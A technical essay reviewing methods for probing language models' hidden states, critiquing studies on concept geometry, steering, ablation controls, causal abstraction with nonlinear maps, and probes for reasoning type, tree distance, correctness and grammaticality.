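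Park and colleagues reported that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. Their explanation was that changing the kind of animal shouldn't change whether the output is about an animal. Nava and Wyart built vectors using only their formula for the scores and found nearly the same right angles. The angles are therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

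### A statistical origin doesn't rule out use

Nava and Wyart also conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but that its usefulness doesn't cause it. Their results don't establish this for language models. Training adjusts a language model's weights to improve its predictions, and information about which words occur together improves predictions, so word statistics may well shape the vectors because the resulting shape is useful.

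The superficial statistics and the representations of the real world that Gurnee and Tegmark contrast can also overlap. A model trained only on text can learn geography only from that text. If nearby places are mentioned together more often, the statistics contain real information about where places are, and a model could learn it and use it to answer questions. Karkada and colleagues accept this, and cite work in which language models use such shapes in their representations to do arithmetic and to decide where to break lines.

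*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's data on songs, films and books to fit a curve through the hidden states of Llama-2-7b, with a point on the curve for each release year. Modell then took 1,400 works not used in the fitting, prompted the model to complete each one's release year, and added the vector for a different year to the hidden state at the end of the work's title. In the early and middle layers, this made the model more likely to answer with a year close to the one added. From about layer 20, it had no effect.

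The steering only partly worked, but the answers moved with the target year, so a general disturbance of the model can't explain the effect. Gurnee and Tegmark had similarly found a single neuron whose value followed release dates, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Llama-2 can therefore use date information in its hidden states, even if that information came from word statistics.

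### When the dataset is the label

Test data can make a probe's results misleading even when word associations are not the problem. Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell three types of reasoning apart, using 250 problems of each type, with each type drawn from its own dataset. A second probe identified the dataset with the same 100% accuracy, but the two are really the same probe because the type and dataset labels always coincide.

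To find out what the probe was detecting, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation between the types of reasoning.

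But accuracy had to fall to chance, whatever the model represents. Subtracting what the dataset predicts amounts to subtracting the average hidden state μ of that dataset:

r = h − μ(dataset)

Each dataset contains only one type of reasoning, so the hidden states for all three types now average to zero. As in the exclusive-or example, a linear probe then has no difference in averages to use. Even if Qwen had a direction that perfectly identified deductive reasoning, this step would have removed it. The same procedure would also remove grammaticality from Li and Kim's models if every grammatical sentence came from one source and every ungrammatical one from another.

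Sahoo and colleagues mention among their limitations that the procedure might remove genuine information along with format. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave that for later work. In another check, they kept only the two datasets with four answer options. The probe was still nearly perfect, so it doesn't need the number of options, but it could still be using vocabulary, subject matter or the type of reasoning. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time, and take this as a sign that the number is an easy clue. But 33.3% is chance, and something probably went wrong in that test. One dataset has two options and the others have four, so a working classifier should get all of the first dataset and half of the rest right, or about 67%.

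They also tested whether the differences between the types affect the model's answers. They took up to 15 problems that Qwen had answered wrongly and added the difference between the average hidden states of two types at layer 32. Qwen then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added each of 20 random vectors of the same length instead. Five of the random vectors did at least as well as the real difference, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286.

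Without the random directions as a control, the 40% could have looked like a success for the real direction. But the experiment is too small to show that the real direction has no effect. With 15 problems, 40% is six correct answers, and the random directions averaged just under five. The test also mainly measures whether the answers improve, and a change in the type of reasoning wouldn't necessarily improve them.

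The study therefore doesn't show that format is the explanation, despite the claim in its title that probes detect "Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode". To separate format from type of reasoning, researchers need data in which the type of reasoning varies independently of the dataset. For example, they could include several types of reasoning in each dataset, or train a probe on some datasets and test it on others that contain the same types.

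### Questions with misleading clues

A stronger design makes the superficial clue point to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) probed four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs some calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something, such as by making a booking. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. Half of the 1,600 training requests come from sets of eight that share a topic and include one request from each class, so the topic is a poor clue to the class.

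On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8% of the time. Three classifiers given only the text did so 83.3 to 86.0% of the time. Two of them used counts of words or short sequences, and the third used vectors from a separate text embedding model. The wording of most ordinary requests is evidently enough to predict all three labels.

Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says how many cables are listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests that the model has to look up live data, but the answer is in the request.

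| All three labels correct (%) | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Text embedding model | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B probe | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B probe | 92.5 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B probe | 94.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 7B probe | 92.5 | 58.2 |

On the misleading requests, the probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from at most 9 points to between 20 and 24. If the probes had relied on the same clues as the text classifiers, they should have done about as badly, so they must be using something in the hidden states that those classifiers miss. The probes' own scores also fell by 30 to 34 points, so part of their success on ordinary requests does depend on wording. Sahoo and colleagues' design could not have produced such a mixed result, because it had no examples where the clue did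 not match the label.

The test is limited because language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, which may have their own regularities, and because a better text classifier might narrow the gap with the probes. Choo and colleagues also report that the language models did much worse than the probes when asked to name the three labels in words, with 54 to 69% correct on the ordinary requests. They describe the information as "structured but silent". But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt gave the models only four examples, which could partly explain why the models did worse.

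Barenholtz recommends a similar test for maps and timelines, using places and people whose location or date differs from what their names suggest. Paris, Texas, would be one such place. A probe that depends on the usual associations of the word "Paris" would place it in France, whatever the rest of the sentence said. If a probe on a language model's hidden states placed it in Texas when the sentence mentioned a Dallas suburb or a Texan sheriff, the model must have used that context to distinguish the two cities.

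## Does the model use the structure a probe finds?

A probe can decode information that a language model doesn't use in its predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They chose training sentences in which certain properties, such as the tense of the verb, couldn't help with the answer. Probes could still decode these properties from the trained models, largely because the word vectors the models started from already contained them. In artificial tasks, probes scored well above chance even on properties that varied at random. Such properties can persist because training puts little pressure on a network to remove information it doesn't need.

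### Removing a direction

The simplest test of whether a model uses a property is ablation, which removes a direction or subspace from the hidden states to see how the output changes. For a direction w of length 1, the altered state is

(I − P)h = h − (w·h)w, where P = wwᵀ

Multiplying h by the matrix P gives the part of h that lies along w, and subtracting this part from h leaves a state whose score along w is zero. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), the score is 7 and the altered state is (0.8, −0.6). To remove a subspace of several dimensions, we use P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The model's later layers then run on the altered states.

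Removing a probe's direction doesn't necessarily remove the property. In the earlier example of two correlated coordinates, the class averages differed only in the first coordinate. The best probe pointed along (1, −0.9) and was 87% accurate. If we project out that direction, a new probe is still about 60% accurate. If we instead project out the difference of means, (1, 0), only the second coordinate remains. It has the same distribution in both classes, so no probe can beat chance.

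Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states, a method they call amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, projected out its direction, trained another on what remained, and continued until probes did no better than guessing. They then measured how much worse BERT predicted words. Removing many directions of any kind may do damage, so they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model to check that losing this property caused the damage. How well a probe could decode a property didn't predict how much BERT's predictions worsened without it.

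The model might still use a property even if ablation has no effect, because it could also store that property nonlinearly or at another token. An effect, in turn, could come from another property that shares the removed directions. Removing a random subspace can also be too weak a control. A random k-dimensional subspace contains on average only k/d of a d-dimensional hidden state's squared length, while a probe's directions may contain much more. Removing the probe's directions could then do more damage because it changes the hidden states more.

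### Finding paths through a tree

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used ablation to test whether models use a tree-like representation when they reason about trees. They gave models small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes, drawn in text. In one tree, the root is 5 and its children are 0 and 3. Node 0 has children 6 and 2, and node 3 has children 4 and 1. The model has to write the shortest path from one node to another, so the correct answer for 6 to 4 is "6 0 5 3 4". In half of the 1,000 problems, the model has to write one such path, and in the rest it has to continue to a second destination.

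The researchers tested three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning and three older Qwen chat models. The largest reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 88.5% of the problems, and the best chat model solved 17.9%. The researchers reduced the hidden state of each node in the model's written answer to the ten directions that varied most, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers. They then trained a probe to predict the distance between two nodes, using up to five dimensions, and a linear probe to predict a node's depth. Unlike the structural probe, the distance probe doesn't square its distances, so it can't match these trees exactly.

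The distance probe worked best in the middle to late layers of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with an average squared error of 0.40. It did better than a baseline with shuffled nodes, and probes trained on five separate parts of the data found similar subspaces. The distance probe was also more accurate on problems the model had solved. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 at its best layer.

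Dawes and colleagues trained the probes on trees with one or two levels below the root, then tested them on trees with three or four. On problems that the model solved, the distance probe's correlation stayed high in the middle to late layers, while the depth probe's was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that a model can represent distance through local relations between nodes, but that representing depth requires a stable reference to the root.

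Position in the answer could explain much of this. In "6 0 5 3 4", nodes 6 and 3 are three edges apart in the tree and three places apart in the answer. The same holds for every pair of nodes on a shortest path, and the probe compares nodes only within one answer. So on problems with a single destination, a probe that detected only position could get every distance right whenever the model's answer was correct. With two destinations, it would go wrong only when the path doubled back. Position would predict distance just as well in deeper trees but would be a poor guide to depth, which fits the transfer results. It would predict distance less well on wrong answers, where consecutive nodes may not be neighbours in the tree. The baseline with shuffled nodes doesn't test this explanation, because shuffling also breaks the link between position and distance. A probe that received only the positions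 would be a better baseline.

### What the ablation removed

For the ablation, the researchers combined the five dimensions of the distance probe with the direction of the depth probe. They removed this subspace at layer 31 of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, then retested the model on the problems it had previously got right. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of the model's reasoning text. It fell slightly more when they removed the six principal components of the node tokens. They also removed random six-dimensional subspaces, which they considered the easiest baseline to beat.

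The removed subspace matters to the model, but perhaps only because it holds so much of the variance. The probe's six dimensions come from the ten that hold about 90% of the variance at the node tokens, whereas a random six-dimensional subspace of the full space, which has about 5,000 dimensions, would hold around 0.1%. Random six-dimensional subspaces of the same ten dimensions would be a fairer control.

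Another experiment in the paper gives similar evidence. When Dawes and colleagues gave the probes 50 principal components instead of 10, the probes predicted distances better, but removing their subspace changed the model's output much less. The researchers think the extra components added noise to the subspace. The result would also make sense if the change in output depended on how much variance the ablation removed, rather than how much of the tree it removed.

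### Maths problems and other hierarchies

The researchers repeated the test on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems for schoolchildren. They used 400 written solutions each from the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and the chat model of the same size. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on, which gave a graph of steps. The probes were weaker here. Their best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the reasoning model, and 0.26 for distance and 0.52 for depth in the chat model.

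The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percentage points, on problems that each model had originally solved:

| Subspace removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same number of dimensions | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The reasoning model had solved 364 problems, so its drops of 5.49 and 2.75 points correspond to 20 and 10 problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing depth and distance together also did less damage than removing distance alone, which suggests the results are noisy. In the chat model, the drops correspond to about 103 and 19 problems. That difference is too large to be due to chance, though the objection about variance still applies. Dawes and colleagues think the chat model's calculations are more fragile, since even the random ablation did more damage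 there. They don't conclude that it has a stronger representation of hierarchy.

These tests count only problems that the model had originally solved, so they can register damage but not improvement. A test on HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning, counted both. For 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, the reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

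| | No ablation | Probe's subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 33 originally correct | 33 | 17 | 24 |
| Of the 49 originally wrong | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| Total correct | 33 | 33 | 35 |

Removing the probe's subspace made 16 correct answers wrong and 16 wrong answers correct, so accuracy didn't change. The subspace evidently affects the answers, but if the model relied on it to find common ancestors, accuracy should have fallen. The other task, on the leaves of trees, was uninformative because the model got only 2 of 83 questions right even before the removal. The depth probe still reached a correlation of 0.91 across the two tasks, so the model could fail a question about a tree even when its hidden states contained the depth of the nodes. Dawes and colleagues call the results outside the original tree problems supportive but exploratory, and accept that what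 a probe can decode may differ from what affects behaviour.

### Ablation doesn't test distances

Even a perfectly controlled ablation would leave the geometry open. Suppose the rows of a matrix B span the subspace that a distance probe reads. The projection onto it is

P = Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B

If we replace B with AB, where A is any invertible matrix, A cancels and P stays the same. But A can stretch and skew the subspace, so the two probes can predict very different distances. A hyperbolic probe that first applies B to the hidden states would also give the same ablation as a flat probe with the same B. The experiment can show that the model depends on something in the subspace, but not that it uses the distances there, or which kind.

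To test whether the model uses the distances, researchers could move one node's hidden state to where the probe would expect a different node, then check whether the model continues the path from the new node. Nanda and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Othello, and the model's legal moves changed to fit the altered board. A change that produces a specific, predicted answer is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, which many kinds of damage can cause.

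### When a map can make any network fit

Researchers make such predictions systematically in a framework called causal abstraction. They start with a hypothetical algorithm that has an intermediate variable, look for the part of the hidden state that stores this variable, and replace that part with its value from another input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements that change the model's output as the algorithm predicts.

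For example, a model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". An algorithm for this task could store whether the giver was named first or second, and then choose the other name. If researchers replace this stored value with the one from a sentence where the giver is named first, the model should answer "Kristi".

The variable may not occupy its own coordinates, so researchers train an invertible alignment map φ. They compute φ(h), swap some of the resulting coordinates, and return to the model's coordinates with φ⁻¹. Most studies use a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that one can then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

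- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also used the second assumption to prove that hidden states contain as much information as the text. It lets a sufficiently flexible map identify each input from its hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable for that input, and store the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map must produce a hidden state that leads to the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm by itself, whatever the network does.

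Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on the task with the two names, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learn this task in training, but a nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't solve it. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

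The test sentences were new, but they used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that weren't in the training sentences, it failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it may not be possible to learn that map from a limited number of examples, and a learned map may not work on other examples. In another task, comparing pairs of vectors, every kind of map stayed at around 50% for one of the algorithms, apparently because the nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough.

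Linear maps may miss variables that a model stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find an algorithm that the model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. They are inclined to trust the linear maps here because those maps follow the model's progress, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

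Researchers who intervene on the model therefore still need the restrictions and controls that ordinary probes need. Tests with random weights and with new names both revealed the problem in these experiments, and either is easy to add. Ablation with a linear probe is less vulnerable, because researchers choose the projection without training it to produce a particular output. But swapping a variable stored in curved space would require a nonlinear map, and researchers would face the same choice.

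### Probes that predict the result of an intervention

Most probes are trained on labels that describe the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* instead labels hidden states by their effect on the model's answer. The researchers ran each question through a model twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to answer directly. They then replaced the last hidden state of the direct prompt with a hidden state from the written reasoning, at the same layer. They labelled the state from the reasoning "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They did this for every token of the reasoning, up to a limit of 400, on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks.

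Only 17% of the states in the Llama model and 28% in the Qwen model were recovering. Linear probes predicted the label on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. A probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, for both models. But the average AUROC across tasks was only 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, so most of what the probes detected was specific to a task.

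The label shows that a hidden state as a whole can lead to the right answer, which an ordinary label doesn't show, but the probe still finds only a correlation. For example, the researchers counted a patch as failed when the model's continuation contained no answer, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the model is about to write an answer or is in the middle of an unrelated phrase. The control for position, which all 50 main probes passed, doesn't rule this out.

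The researchers also tried to use the difference between the two kinds of state. For each question, they averaged its recovering states and subtracted half the average of its failed states. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction:

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69 | 77 |
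| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

The question's own direction did better than step-by-step reasoning, with about a tenth as many tokens. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose which states to compute the direction from. Each question had 185 to 238 states on average, and at least one was recovering for 96 to 98% of the questions, so the direction may contain little more than the answer. This makes the comparison unfair, because step-by-step reasoning is done without access to the correct answer.

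Using the average direction for a task brought no improvement, even on the questions used to compute it. A model built to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone didn't help either. A single probe can identify the states that work across a task, so they have something in common, but the experiment gives no evidence that this shared part makes them work.

### Hidden states compared with the model's answers

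Many studies report that probes give better answers than the model itself, which could not happen if the model used everything in its hidden states. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 multiple-choice questions and averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They used this average as a direction for choosing answers to new questions, and compared it with choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability per token. On a set of science questions, using the direction raised accuracy from 48% to 80% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 29% to 80% for a Llama model with 8 billion.

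These gains are weaker evidence of unused knowledge than they seem. The probability of an answer's text depends on how common its wording is, and doesn't measure which answer the model would pick if it saw all the options. The comparison is especially unfavourable to the model on TruthfulQA, because people often repeat misconceptions, which makes the wrong answers more probable. The probe also had 50 labelled examples from the same test, so it could have learned how correct answers tend to be phrased. A direction learned from the science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose between answers a model wrote freely, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's ordinary answers. They attribute this to a difference in format between the free answers and the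 short answers used to find the direction.

Other recent studies find only small gains once the baseline is strong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model's answers would be correct, and compared the hidden states with features of the prompt, including how hard that category of question was. The hidden states added 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the model's output raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. The gains were below 0.005 on questions about whether an identifier existed in a database, where the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen and left little room for improvement.

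*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests why correctness is hard to decode. An answer's correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so the model needn't represent it. But the late hidden states must contain information in some form about whether the model will refuse to answer, because they are part of the computation that determines this.

Probes do seem to have an advantage for some numerical facts. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) compared language models' written answers about economic statistics with estimates from linear models trained on their hidden states. The language models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and one was trained for reasoning. With a few dozen labelled examples, the linear models were often more accurate, especially for less common statistics. They could have learned each statistic's typical size and range from the labels,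 while the language models had to supply these themselves. But estimates transferred from other statistics also beat the written answers, without any labels for the target statistic. Labels for the target statistic can't explain that result, though associations between place names and wealth could.

A probe can also do better than a model's output because the output depends on more than the property being probed. Wang and colleagues compared their grammaticality probes with the average log probability per token from the same models. On sentence pairs from BLiMP, the probe identified the grammatical sentence more often than log probability did in all six models, by about 1 percentage point for OLMo-3-7B and 13 for Gemma-2-9B. The gap was larger when the sentences weren't compared in pairs. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.79 for the probe and 0.58 for probability. Probability depends on topic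 and vocabulary as well as grammar, and the effects of topic and vocabulary largely cancel out when two sentences differ by a single word.

Probability instead did better than the probe on grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and dataset. Adding the probability to the probe's input didn't consistently help, perhaps because the hidden states already contained much of that information. Linear probes could predict the average log probability from the last hidden state with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68.

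Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have, to some extent, learned a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differs from probability. Their comparison supports this better than a high score alone would, because a probe that only recovered probability would also have done well on plausibility. Training doesn't require the models to give every grammatical sentence a higher probability than every ungrammatical one, so the difference from probability doesn't show that they fail to use what they have learned about grammar. The comparison also doesn't show that they use the probe's direction. One could test that by removing the direction while a model writes and checking whether the model makes more grammatical mistakes than when one removes another direction with the same variance.
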